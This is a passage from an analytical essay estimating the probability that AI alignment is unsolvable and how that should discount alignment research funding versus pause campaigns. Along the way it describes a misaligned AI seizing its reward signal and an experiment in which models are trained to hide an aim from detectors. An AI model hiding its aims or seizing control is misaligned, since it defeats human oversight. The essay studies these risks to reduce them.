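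Estimates of the work done so far vary, but this makes little difference to the probability of unsolvability. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 620 full-time technical workers in 2025 and finds that the number has grown by 21% a year. If the number had always grown at that rate, the total work done by 2025 would be about 3,600 person-years. One academic commented that the count leaves out many people who work on safety at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations. Dearnaley's highest estimate was 27,000 person-years. The probability rises from 20% to 23% with 3,600 person-years, and to 28% with 27,000.

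The prior and the range of difficulty matter much more, as the table shows for 10,000 person-years of work.

| Work a solution might need, in person-years | F(z) | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 billion | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 10 million | 25% | 7% | 25% | 57% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 50% | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 100 to 20,000 | 87% | 29% | 66% | 88% |

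The last row describes someone who was sure that alignment would be fairly easy if it was solvable at all. After 10,000 person-years of failure, that person has to become pessimistic about whether it is solvable. Someone who always expected an enormous job has learned nothing yet. So the lack of a solution should lower confidence in solvability more for people who expected alignment to be easy than for those who expected it to be hard.

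Davidson found the same pattern for AGI. He started with a 20% probability in 1956 that it was impossible, and updated on each year up to 2020 in which nobody built it. If the chance of success in the first year was one in 1,000, the probability of impossibility rose to 21%. If it was one in 100, it rose to 29%, and if it was one in ten, to 67%. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines*, he adds that a first-year chance of one in two raises it to 92%. Davidson considered the very large rises implausible and took them as a reason to assume a lower chance of early success. People can also use the formula to check whether their assumptions about difficulty lead to a conclusion they don't believe.

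A commenter on the Global Priorities Project's article describes an engineer who thinks a bridge design has a 25% chance of being possible, and who would lower that to under 10% after working on it for some time without success. By the formula, that drop is justified only if the engineer had at least a two-thirds chance of finding the design in that time, assuming it was possible. An engineer who knows bridges may have good grounds for that assumption. Nobody has comparable grounds for alignment, since no one has aligned a superhuman system before.

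The early work might not count. Davidson's updates almost disappear if serious work towards AGI only became possible around 2000. Similarly, if researchers can't make real progress on aligning superhuman systems until they have nearly superhuman systems to study, most of the 10,000 person-years were preparation. F(z) would then be close to zero, and the probability of unsolvability would stay near 20%.

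In the example, if AI systems brought the total to the equivalent of a million person-years without success, F(z) would be 75% and the probability of unsolvability would be 50%. At ten million the formula gives 100%, but only because the example sets a sharp upper limit on the work a solution could need, which a sensible range would not have.

### What the lack of an impossibility proof shows

If alignment is unsolvable, someone might have proved it by now. The lack of a proof is more reassuring the more likely someone was to find one. Christiano and the researcher Wei Dai disagreed about this in the comments on Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019).

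The post describes a simplified world in which people have a magic box. Given a rule for scoring strings of n binary digits, the box finds the highest-scoring string using only as much computation as checking n of them. For 100 digits, that means 100 checks instead of about 10^30. Someone could build a powerful but misaligned AI by using the box twice, first to find a program that predicts the AI's sensor data, including a reward signal, and then to find a way of acting that earns a high reward. The resulting AI might seize control of the reward signal. Christiano asked whether anyone could use the box to build an AI that is almost as efficient and equally good at gaining influence, but stays responsive to people's instructions. He chose this simplified world partly because a proof that the answer is no should be easier to find there.

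Dai replied that aligned AI could be impossible even if there is no clear argument that it is. He compared the questions people might ask with four classes of problems in complexity theory. Two of them are NP, where short evidence can confirm a "yes", and coNP, where it can confirm a "no". The other two are one level up. Σ₂P covers questions about whether some x works against every y, and Π₂P covers questions about whether every x fails against some y. Dai also compared the questions with the work of cryptographers, who design and attack ciphers.

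| Question about AI designs | Class | What a direct answer takes | How cryptographers handle the similar question about ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this design have a flaw? | NP | One flaw | Individual researchers find flaws |
| Is this design free of flaws? | coNP | Ruling out every possible flaw | Many people attack the cipher and fail |
| Is there a design without flaws? | Σ₂P | One design, with every flaw ruled out | The whole field takes part in government-sponsored contests |
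| Does every design have a flaw? | Π₂P | A flaw in each possible design | They leave it unsolved |

The last question is a smaller version of asking whether any aligned AI design exists. If a design is a string of 100 binary digits, there are about 10^30 designs, and a direct proof that all of them are flawed has to identify a flaw in each one. According to Dai, cryptographers don't know how to prove that every cipher above a certain speed is insecure, and their failure to design a secure cipher that fast is very weak evidence that none exists.

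Christiano answered that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument for why, though he admitted that alignment might be an exception. A single reason can rule out every design at once, as conservation of energy does for perpetual motion wheels. Complexity classes describe the hardest problems of a given kind, but alignment may have structure that allows a short argument. Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that striking coincidences in mathematics have reasons, also supports Christiano's view, since the failure of every possible design would be a striking coincidence. But it can take a long time for anyone to find the reason.

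Christiano also said it seems harder to determine whether aligned AI is impossible than whether there is any hope for AI that people can know to be aligned. Dai placed the second question in NP, because someone could answer it by producing one design with a clear argument for its safety. Dai thought it would probably be bad news if no such design existed, even if nobody could show that aligned AI was impossible. Alignment would then be unsolvable on the certified-system reading, but not necessarily on the existence reading.

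A proof of unsolvability in Christiano's toy world might show only that an aligned AI has to be noticeably less efficient than a misaligned one, because he required the aligned AI to be almost as efficient. Dai suggested starting with an aligned AI that could be as inefficient as necessary. Another commenter, Buck, pointed out that the box can search for an input on which a given AI behaves badly. People could then refuse to run any AI for which the box finds one, so the worst outcome would be a system that does nothing. This assumes that people can write a test for bad behaviour, and writing one is a large part of the problem in the real world.

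Researchers have published many impossibility results about alignment, but these results concern particular methods. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reviews theorems showing that no way of combining people's preferences meets several natural conditions at once. It adds results about filters with limited computing power and about training that makes bad outputs rarer but leaves them all possible. We should expect results like these whether or not alignment is solvable. Even Großmann (November 2026) offers no proof that covers every design.

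To include the missing proof in the calculation, let G be the probability that someone would have proved alignment unsolvable by now if it is. The formula becomes

u(1 − G) / (u(1 − G) + (1 − u)(1 − F(z)))

In this example, the prior probability of unsolvability, u, is 20%, and the chance that a solution would have been found by now if one existed, F(z), is 25%. G is the chance that a proof of unsolvability would have been found by now if alignment were unsolvable. Dai's view suggests that G is low. If G is 10%, the probability of unsolvability is 23%, compared with 25% if G is zero. If Christiano is right that unsolvable problems usually have an argument showing that they are unsolvable, and people have looked for one hard enough to make G 60%, the probability is 12%. If G equals F(z), the lack of a proof and the lack of a solution cancel out as evidence, and the probability stays at 20%.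 A low G is more plausible at present, because few people have looked for such a proof and nobody has stated the problem precisely enough to prove much about it.

### Separate credences for the three readings

The estimates below are illustrative. They count alignment as successful if the chance of catastrophe over a system's lifetime is below one in a thousand.

| Reading | Illustrative credence |
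|---|---|
| Universal: no method can judge or align every possible AI system | Above 95% |
| Certified-system: nobody can build a superhuman system and know that it is aligned | About 7–33% |
| Existence: no aligned superhuman system is possible | About 0.1–3% |

Rice's theorem nearly settles the universal reading, and cryptography gives a further reason to accept it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that most cryptographers believe any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If so, no practical method can judge every finished network. The remaining few percent reflect doubts about definitions, since someone with unlimited computing power could check every case if memory and input length are limited.

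The universal reading, under which alignment is unsolvable if no method can turn every AI into an aligned one, shouldn't worry people much. Christiano said in 2019 that such a result would not necessarily be damning, because a method might still work almost all the time. ARC plans to watch a network during training and record each new structure as it forms, so that researchers never have to make sense of an arbitrary scrambled network.

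For the certified-system reading, the low end of the range assumes a prior of 10%, 3,600 person-years of work, and a 40% chance that a proof of impossibility would have appeared by now. The high end assumes a prior of 25%, 27,000 person-years of work, and a 5% chance that such a proof would have appeared. Both ends assume a difficulty between 1,000 and 10 million person-years. The priors are lower than for a random algorithm problem because developers can choose which system to build and because alignment is a messy problem. They are well above zero because nobody can yet state what a certificate of alignment would have to establish, and because developers can't safely test how a system behaves when it could actually take power.

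Christiano's research plan gives some support to the lower half of that range. It rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, so researchers could in principle work out why a network behaves well and whether it would continue to. He thinks this is very likely. If it is true, some evidence would distinguish an aligned network from one that only looks aligned, and the certified-system reading would hold only if people could never obtain that evidence. The second bet, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the network. If only the second bet fails, the explanations might still exist but be too hard to find, which could make alignment intractable in practice rather than unsolvable in principle.

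The formula can't give a probability for the existence reading, but that probability can't exceed the one for the certified-system reading, because the existence reading implies the certified-system reading. Suppose someone gives the certified-system reading 20% and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 5% chance that no aligned system exists. Their probability for the existence reading is then 1%. The 5% is low because a fast simulation of kind and wise people seems to be both superhuman and aligned, and no known law rules it out. It isn't zero because every mind might go wrong once it has enough power, and because, as Remmelt complains, people who call alignment solvable in principle rarely give much of an argument.

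Future results should move the certified-system figure more than the other two, though perhaps not by much at a time. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose ARC's success would refute unsolvability under the certified-system reading, and someone starts with a 23% credence in it. Their credence would fall to zero if ARC succeeded and rise to 0.23/0.9, or about 26%, if it failed.

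## How much should this possibility lower a tractability estimate?

If alignment is unsolvable, research aimed at solving it will fail, so a funder who thinks this is possible should value the research less than one who is sure a solution exists. In the example with a 20% prior and 10,000 person-years of work without success, the probability of unsolvability came to 25% on the certified-system reading. The simplest response is to reduce the estimated value of the research by a quarter. That is often, but not always, about right, and the correction is small compared with other uncertainties about alignment research.

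### Three factors

Funders often compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good effectively, Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a formal version in late 2014. In that version, the good done by one extra person-year is a product of three ratios:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person-year)

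The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose solving a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, 100 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. One more person increases the effort by 1%, which solves about 0.1% of the problem and is worth 1 unit. If 10,000 people already worked on it, one more would be worth 0.01 units.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scores each factor on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. It measures tractability by the share of the remaining problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort. A problem scores 6 if that share is 10% and 4 if it is 1%. Reducing alignment's tractability by 25% lowers its score by a quarter of a point. 80,000 Hours regards a gap of three points or less between two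 problems as a close call.

### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much of the alignment problem a doubling of effort would solve. Cotton-Barratt's article for the Global Priorities Project offers a way to estimate this for problems such as nuclear fusion, whose difficulty people don't know even to within a factor of ten. It assumes that people solve a problem completely once they have put in a threshold amount of work, D, and get nothing before that.

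1. Nobody knows D, so spread its probability evenly over every doubling of work between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance that z units of work are enough is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).
2. If people have put in z units without success, D must lie between z and y. On a logarithmic scale, the width of that range is ln(y/z).
3. One more unit of work covers a stretch about 1/z long on the same scale. Dividing this by the width gives its chance of success, 1/(z ln(y/z)).

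The lower limit x affects how surprising the failure so far is, and so the probability of unsolvability, but not how likely the next unit of work is to succeed if a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt recommends this kind of model when no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than about 30% likely. The earlier example meets that condition, since it spread difficulty from 1,000 to 10 million person-years and gave each of the four tenfold ranges 25%.

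People who know nothing about a problem's scale could instead use a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/z, where α reflects how hard such problems usually are. Cotton-Barratt warns that this version implies the problem is certainly solvable, although "some problems will turn out to be impossible". The version with an upper limit also implies this unless people add a separate probability that no solution exists.

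In the comments, a reader used the example of practising a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books to point out that Cotton-Barratt's model assumes the task is possible. Cotton-Barratt agreed, and said that if a problem has probability p of being solvable, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if the problem were surely solvable. People can use their best current estimate of p for today's decisions without working out how it will change later.

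### The next thousand person-years

Suppose that people have put 10,000 person-years into alignment without solving it, and that a solution would take at most 10 million. If alignment is solvable, the formula gives each extra person-year about a 1 in 69,000 chance of succeeding, and the next 1,000 person-years about a 1.4% chance. With a 25% probability of unsolvability, p is 0.75, and the overall chance for those 1,000 person-years falls to about 1.0%.

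| Most work a solution could need, in person-years | Surely solvable | 25% unsolvable | 50% unsolvable | 90% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.41% |
| 10 million | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.69% | 0.14% |
| 10 billion | 0.69% | 0.52% | 0.34% | 0.07% |

Raising the upper limit from 10 million to 10 billion person-years halves the chance, as would a 50% probability that alignment is unsolvable. So someone who thinks alignment is 25% likely to be unsolvable may gain more by thinking about how hard it could be than by refining the 25%. With the higher limit, the same 20% prior gives a 23% probability of unsolvability instead of 25%, which barely changes the result.

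The amount of work already done matters even more in this case. Estimates of it range from about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. With the limit of 10 million person-years, the next 1,000 have a 3.1% chance of success if the low estimate is right and a 0.6% chance if the high one is, before any discount for unsolvability.

If a person-year costs $250,000, the next 1,000 person-years cost $250 million. Dividing that by their chance of success gives the cost per expected solution. This is about $18 billion if alignment is certainly solvable, $24 billion if there is a 25% chance that it isn't, and $48 billion if, in addition, the upper limit is 10 billion person-years.

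If the 1,000 person-years of work fail, the probability of unsolvability rises only from 25.0% to 25.3%, so people deciding on a modest amount of work can ignore future updates. Failure of a 90,000 person-year programme would raise the probability to 33%, so a sensible funder would plan to reconsider along the way.

Cotton-Barratt's follow-up article connects the model to the three factors and expresses tractability as θp/ln(y/z), where θ corrects for how far reality departs from the model. Sending people to other stars has a very low θ because no amount of money could make it happen soon. Alignment might too, if researchers need to study nearly superhuman systems before they can make real progress. In that case, the 1.0% is too high for reasons unrelated to unsolvability.

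### When a quarter is the wrong discount

The rule about p is exact if all the work's value comes from solving the problem, p is the probability that the problem is solvable, and nobody has already accounted for p elsewhere. Each of these conditions can fail for alignment.

People can easily double-count the possibility that alignment is unsolvable. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it, so an expert who says that doubling the effort would solve 10% of alignment may have already allowed for that possibility. If so, cutting the figure to 7.5% would count it twice. The same problem could arise with Cotton-Barratt's estimate for fusion. With annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a solution, and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current total, each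 extra dollar is worth about 0.5 × 1,000/(5 × ln 100) = $22. The 50% already allows for both the chance that fusion power is impossible and the chance that it is too hard, so multiplying by the chance that it is possible would be a mistake.

Research can also reduce risk without solving the problem. Großmann, who argues that alignment can't be guaranteed in general, still calls it "an important form of risk control". Gan's (2026) model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* has no threshold. An AI lab divides its computing power between developing more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger of losing control at every later moment. At full speed, development lasts 18 months and 5% of computing power goes to safety. If full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from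 customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. Gan based these numbers on judgements about risk, so they are illustrations rather than predictions.

Suppose research would cut the risk by 24 percentage points, as in Gan's first scenario, if alignment is solvable, and by 12 points if it isn't. If the probability of unsolvability is 25%, the expected cut is 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 12, or 21 points, a discount of 12.5%. Simply multiplying 24 by 0.75 gives 18 points, a discount of 25%, which is twice what it should be.

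The choice of reading makes a much bigger difference. The universal reading doesn't rule out making a particular system safe, so it should not lower the estimate for research on particular systems. Someone who overlooks this and gives the universal reading a 95% credence, as the theorems justify, might conclude that alignment research is worth only 5% of what it would otherwise be, which would cut the 1.4% to 0.07%.

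Even if the certified-system reading is true, better training might still raise the chance that a superhuman system is aligned, say from 50% to 60%. Only the existence reading rules that out. Someone with a 25% credence in the certified-system reading and 1% in the existence reading should discount research on better training by between 1% and 25%, depending on how much it would achieve without a certificate.

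### When importance depends on solvability

Multiplying the averages of the three factors is reliable only if the factors are independent of one another. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) describes a box containing one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it in an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1, and almost anyone can solve it. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is actually worth about $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve.

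Alignment may have the same structure. Say the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90% if alignment is unsolvable and 10% if it is solvable, and that a solution would remove all the risk. With a 25% probability of unsolvability, the overall chance of catastrophe is 30%. Someone who uses that 30% as the measure of importance and multiplies it by the 75% chance that alignment is solvable would expect a solution to remove 22.5 percentage points of risk. But a solution can only help if one exists, and the solvable cases contribute only 7.5 points (0.75 × 10) of the overall risk. The simple rule therefore overstates the value of alignment research threefold. Estimating the danger on the assumption that alignment is solvable, and only then multiplying by the probability that it is, avoids this mistake.

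### When there is a deadline

For most research problems, extra work speeds up a solution that someone would have found anyway. Cotton-Barratt's calculation for fusion counts the benefit of having the solution earlier. In a comment on finm's article, Cotton-Barratt notes that this approach is wrong mainly when people need the solution by a particular time. Alignment is such a case if a misaligned superhuman system would leave nobody to try again.

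Suppose that people will have done 100,000 person-years of work by the time someone builds a dangerous system. Starting from 10,000, with an upper limit of 10 million, that covers one of the three remaining tenfold steps. If alignment is solvable, people have a one-in-three chance of solving it in time. With a 25% probability that it is unsolvable, the possible outcomes are:

- 25%: alignment is unsolvable.
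- 50%: a solution exists, but people don't find it in time.
- 25%: people find a solution in time.

On these estimates, alignment is twice as likely to be intractable in practice as unsolvable in principle. Even a proof that a solution exists would raise the chance of success only from 25% to 33%.

The deadline also changes the value of an extra 1,000 person-years, which now help only if the total needed is between 100,000 and 101,000. The chance of that is about 0.14% if alignment is solvable and 0.11% after the discount for possible unsolvability, compared with 1.0% in the estimate that ignored the work others would do anyway. This roughly tenfold drop is unrelated to unsolvability. It could be smaller if early work makes later work more productive, as in Gan's model, where knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

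A short deadline doesn't necessarily mean spending less. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a 1% risk of extinction that spending can reduce but not eliminate. In the model, the best level of spending is 10.2% of GDP a year if the danger comes after twenty years, 15.8% if it comes after ten, and 16.9% if it comes after five, even though the money removes less of the risk in five years than in ten.

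### The value of the next dollar and the size of the budget

Jones's model also shows that a 25% discount on the next dollar doesn't always mean a 25% smaller budget. If φ is the share of the risk that people could remove with unlimited spending, the risk that remains after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending and k measures how effective spending is. Jones treats φ as a known fraction, with a baseline of 50%. But the expected risk is the same if, with probability φ, spending can remove all the risk and otherwise it can't remove any. So the model can also represent the chance that alignment is unsolvable, if we ignore other ways to reduce the risk.

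With Jones's other baseline values, the best spending is 23.2% of GDP if the problem is certainly solvable and 20.2% if there is a 25% chance that it isn't. The cut is only 13% because the first dollars spent remove much more risk than the last, so a smaller budget loses only its least useful part. In Cotton-Barratt's model for a single funder, the best total is proportional to the probability that the problem is solvable, so the same 25% chance would cut it by a quarter. These models were built for different purposes, and the percentages of GDP depend heavily on Jones's assumptions, which include a value of $10 million for an American life and no weight on future generations.

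### Do problems differ much in tractability?

In 2022 Thomas Kwa argued that the tractability of most problems lies within a hundredfold range. *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025) summarises the argument and accepts it with some warnings. The argument starts from a typical problem, in which each doubling of resources solves about 10% of the problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. Kwa thought that few solvable problems were that hard. For example, he expected people to have a good chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis with a thousand times the resources. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be completely solved by a single doubling, and people rarely leave such easy problems unsolved. So for most problems, each doubling should solve between 1% and 100% of the problem.

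The running example for alignment is a typical problem by this standard. If it is solvable, doubling the work from 10,000 to 20,000 person-years has a ln 2/ln 1,000, or 10%, chance of solving it. A 25% probability that it is unsolvable lowers that chance to 7.5%, which is still well within the range.

Kwa assumes that returns to effort are roughly logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in theory, and that people have some way to attack it. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that scientists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. So nobody can use the hundredfold range to argue that alignment must be at least 1% solvable per doubling, because that would assume alignment is solvable, which is the point in question.

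The range can also mislead people who define a problem too broadly. *ITN 201* gives the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people, whose supporters expand the problem to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The importance goes up about a thousandfold, but under the rule of thumb tractability can fall by at most a hundredfold. The plan now looks at least ten times better, although the money would still go to the same 100 people. Someone could make the same mistake by defining alignment as giving superhuman systems perfect values for all time, counting the enormous benefit, and then assuming that this can't be much less tractable than preventing a takeover.

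*ITN 201* recommends counting only the part of a problem that the work could plausibly solve, and reducing the problem's importance to match. Its author thinks no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI down to about zero. If research could remove at most 60% of the risk, the importance estimate should start at 60% of its full value, and p should be applied to that.

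### Single guesses about difficulty

Another mistake is to replace the range of possible difficulties with a single best guess. finm describes people who reason that the world is not on track to solve a problem, that an extra push would probably be enough, and that the whole value of a solution therefore depends on the push. If people have done 10,000 person-years of alignment work and someone guesses that the problem needs exactly 10,500, the next 1,000 look certain to solve it. If the difficulty is instead spread between 10,000 and 10 million person-years, the chance is 1.4%, so the guess makes the work look about 70 times more valuable than it is.

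A precise guess about alignment's difficulty can also make work on it look worthless. As Cotton-Barratt points out in reply, someone who thinks alignment needs exactly a million person-years would give the next 1,000 no chance of solving it. People who allow for a wide range of difficulties will usually find that their own work is unlikely to make the difference but may still be worth doing, an attitude finm calls "moderate fatalism".

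The logarithm limits the effect of mistakes about the range. A thousandfold increase in y, from 10 million to 10 billion, only halves the chance of success. It doesn't limit the effect of mistakes about p, because the value of the work is directly proportional to p. Such mistakes hardly matter when p is around 0.75, but they matter a great deal when p is close to zero.

### When unsolvability is almost certain

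Cotton-Barratt notes that if a problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, p will be very small and "this will kill the tractability". For alignment, the effect on a comparison with other causes is easy to calculate from a starting assumption, such as that alignment research would do 50 times as much good per dollar as the next best cause if alignment were certain to be solvable.

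| Probability that alignment is unsolvable | Good done per dollar, compared with the next best cause |
|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5 times as much |
| 50% | 25 times as much |
| 90% | 5 times as much |
| 98% | The same |
| 99% | Half as much |

If alignment is ahead by a factor of r before the discount, its lead disappears when the probability of unsolvability reaches 1 − 1/r. A twofold lead disappears at 50% and a thousandfold lead at 99.9%. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a 99% probability of unsolvability lowers alignment's score by four points, the gap at which the organisation becomes reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another. In the running example, it would also lower alignment's tractability to 0.1% per doubling, a tenth of the bottom of Kwa's range.

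In Jones's model too, the best spending falls to zero once the probability that spending can't help passes a cut-off. With a 1% risk of extinction and the other baseline values, the cut-off is about 88%, and with a 10% risk it is about 99%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best spending was zero in a third of them. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, explains that in these cases the risk was negligible or efforts to reduce it were ineffective. Across all the simulations, the best spending still averaged about 8% of GDP.

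Small differences in credence that alignment is unsolvable have large effects near certainty. Going from 25% to 26% lowers the value of alignment research by about 1%, while going from 98% to 99% halves it, and going from 99% to 99.9% cuts it to a tenth. Hardly anyone can tell such high credences apart by intuition. Multiplying a tiny chance that alignment is solvable by enormous stakes can still give a large answer, but *ITN 201* warns against relying on such calculations, since a small error in the tiny number can greatly change the result.

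Even for people who are nearly certain that alignment is unsolvable, the size of the discount should depend on what exactly they think is impossible. Yampolskiy is close to certain that nobody can make a superintelligence 100% safe, but he also thinks that more effort makes AI safer. His certainty is therefore no reason to discount research that reduces the risk a hundredfold.

The chance that an argument is mistaken limits how small p can be. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes alignment 99.9% likely to be unsolvable, but there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw like the one in von Neumann's proof, in which case the probability goes back to 25%. The overall probability of unsolvability is then 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 96%. That makes alignment research worth about 4% of what it would be worth if a solution surely existed, instead of 0.1%, and almost all of that 4% comes from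 the possibility that the argument is wrong.

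## What else becomes worth doing if alignment may be unsolvable?

A chance that alignment is unsolvable lowers the expected value of looking for a solution, but it raises the value of not building a superhuman system and of finding out whether a solution exists. People gain a lot by not building such a system if the certified-system reading is true, and they gain by finding out whether a solution exists because the best policy depends on the answer.

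The case for not building superhuman AI is stronger on some readings than others. On the existence reading, every superhuman system would be misaligned, so people should never build one. On the certified-system reading, an uncertified system might still turn out well, but nobody could work out the odds. The universal reading doesn't strengthen the case, because developers could still certify the one system they want to run. A permanent halt could still allow weaker systems whose work people can check. The example below uses the certified-system reading.

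### Research or a campaign for a pause

Suppose a funder can pay for either alignment research or a campaign for a long pause in building more capable AI. The table gives made-up figures for how much good each would do. The campaign would do some good even if alignment is solvable, because a pause gives researchers more time.

| | If alignment is solvable | If alignment is unsolvable | Expected value at a 25% probability of unsolvability |
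|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Campaign for a pause | 4 | 8 | 5 |

If u is the probability that alignment is unsolvable, research is worth 10(1 − u) and the campaign is worth 4(1 − u) + 8u. At u = 25%, research is worth 7.5 and the campaign is worth 5. The two are equal when u is 6/14, or about 43%, and above that the funder should choose the campaign.

If the funder knew for certain whether alignment is solvable, it would choose research in 75% of cases and get 10, and the campaign in the other 25% and get 8. The average is 9.5, which is 2 more than the best the funder can expect without knowing.

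Real evidence is less decisive. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of a discouraging result if alignment is unsolvable and a 20% chance if it is solvable. A discouraging result would raise the probability of unsolvability from 25% to 57%, and the funder would switch to the campaign, which makes the study worth 0.7. If the chances were 60% and 40% instead, a discouraging result would raise the probability only to 33%. The funder would then pay for research whatever the result, so the study would have no value for this choice.

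A funder who initially puts the chance that alignment is unsolvable at 25% should switch only after a result that is more than 2.25 times as likely if alignment is unsolvable as if it is solvable. Even the failure of a very large research programme would probably not be that informative.

The probability of unsolvability at which the funder should switch from research to a pause depends on the payoffs. If a pause would do 7 units of good in the solvable case instead of 4, the funder should switch at 27%. Research could also do harm if alignment is unsolvable. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. If only research's payoff changed, from 0 to −4 in the unsolvable case, the switch point would be 33%.

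Funders can also split their money, and the first part of a budget usually does the most good. Suppose half the money achieves 70% of the benefit, and the benefits of research and the campaign add up. Splitting the original budget equally is then worth 8.75, more than either option alone. Perfect knowledge would add only 0.75, because the funder has already hedged.

### Finding out whether a solution exists

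In 2023, Anthropic said that in a pessimistic scenario, where AI safety is essentially unsolvable, it would gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, which resembles practical intractability, the collective effort might instead go into safety research while AI progress is halted. Anthropic called learning which scenario is true one of its top priorities, and said it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic one until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

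Anthropic's plan is to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe it is. It would treat repeated failure of the techniques as a key sign that the problem is unsolvable, and use the measurements to convince other people. But on the certified-system reading, people can't reliably measure whether a superhuman system is aligned. The techniques could then seem to work when they had failed, and nobody would warn that alignment was failing. Anthropic accepts that the signs may appear suddenly and be hard to spot.

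Studying how hard alignment is might give an earlier warning. Most alignment researchers study how to align AI systems, not how hard it is. One proposed measure is the "alignment tax", which is the time people would take to build AGI if they waited until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe, divided by the time they are on course to take. If they are on course to build it in four years but would need twelve to reach that confidence, the tax is 3. If they could never reach it, the tax would be infinite.

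Showing that alignment is very hard may be easier than solving it, because some of the expected problems should also appear in small systems. For example, one team could train some models to hide an aim, and another team could try to pick them out from a mixed set. The certified-system reading would become less likely if the second team kept succeeding as the models grew, and more likely if it did worse with each larger model, even with full access to the parameters. Neither result would settle the matter, since a superhuman system might hide its aims in ways that no small model could. But the experiment could be more informative than another test of whether a model behaves well.

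### A prize for proving alignment impossible

A proof that alignment is impossible would be much stronger evidence than any experiment. One proposal, made on a forum for alignment researchers, is to offer a prize of perhaps $10 million for such a proof. The proposer's model is the Manhattan Project, where physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. If they had found that it would, governments could have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. That world would have been frightening, but people might have survived in it. If the atmosphere could have ignited and nobody had done the calculation, the first test would have killed everyone.

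A prize for proving alignment impossible is cheap because the sponsor pays only for success, and even failed attempts might show how alignment is possible. The rules would be hard to write, though. Someone could claim a prize for proving the universal reading by citing Rice's theorem, and a proof that no AI can be 100% safe would tell people little they don't already know. The sponsor would need to ask for a proof of the certified-system reading at a stated level of acceptable risk.

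The question about the atmosphere was also much simpler. Physicists could compare the energy that fusing nuclei would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose, but nobody knows what to compare for alignment. A proof that alignment is unsolvable may be very hard to find even if it is.

In the funder's example, suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding a proof if alignment is unsolvable. The search is worth 0.25 × 0.3 × 8, or 0.6, because a proof would let the funder switch to the campaign. If the search fails, the probability of unsolvability falls from 25% to 19%, and the funder continues funding research.

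That calculation assumes that people accept the proof. A computer could check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises describe real AI systems. A proof as disputed as von Neumann's might persuade few people to stop, and the campaign would then achieve much less than 8.

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Paul Christiano said he would be less pessimistic than researchers at MIRI even if nothing like existing techniques could align AI, because people might choose not to build something that would kill them. He thought the strength of the evidence would matter a great deal, since people would be more likely to refrain if the case were clearer. He said he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem were insoluble and nobody could ever explain this better than MIRI already did. But he expected better evidence to appear if humanity really was in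 trouble, since people who tried the obvious methods would learn something about why they failed.

### Who should have to prove what?

Yampolskiy would not wait for a proof of impossibility. In an early version of *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it.

Requiring proof that a problem is solvable before allowing research on it is a poor rule, because the usual way to show that a problem is solvable is to solve it. Mathematicians, for example, spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply matrices without knowing how much faster was possible. Yampolskiy's demand for such proof makes more sense for people who want to build a superhuman system, because a mistake there could be irreversible.

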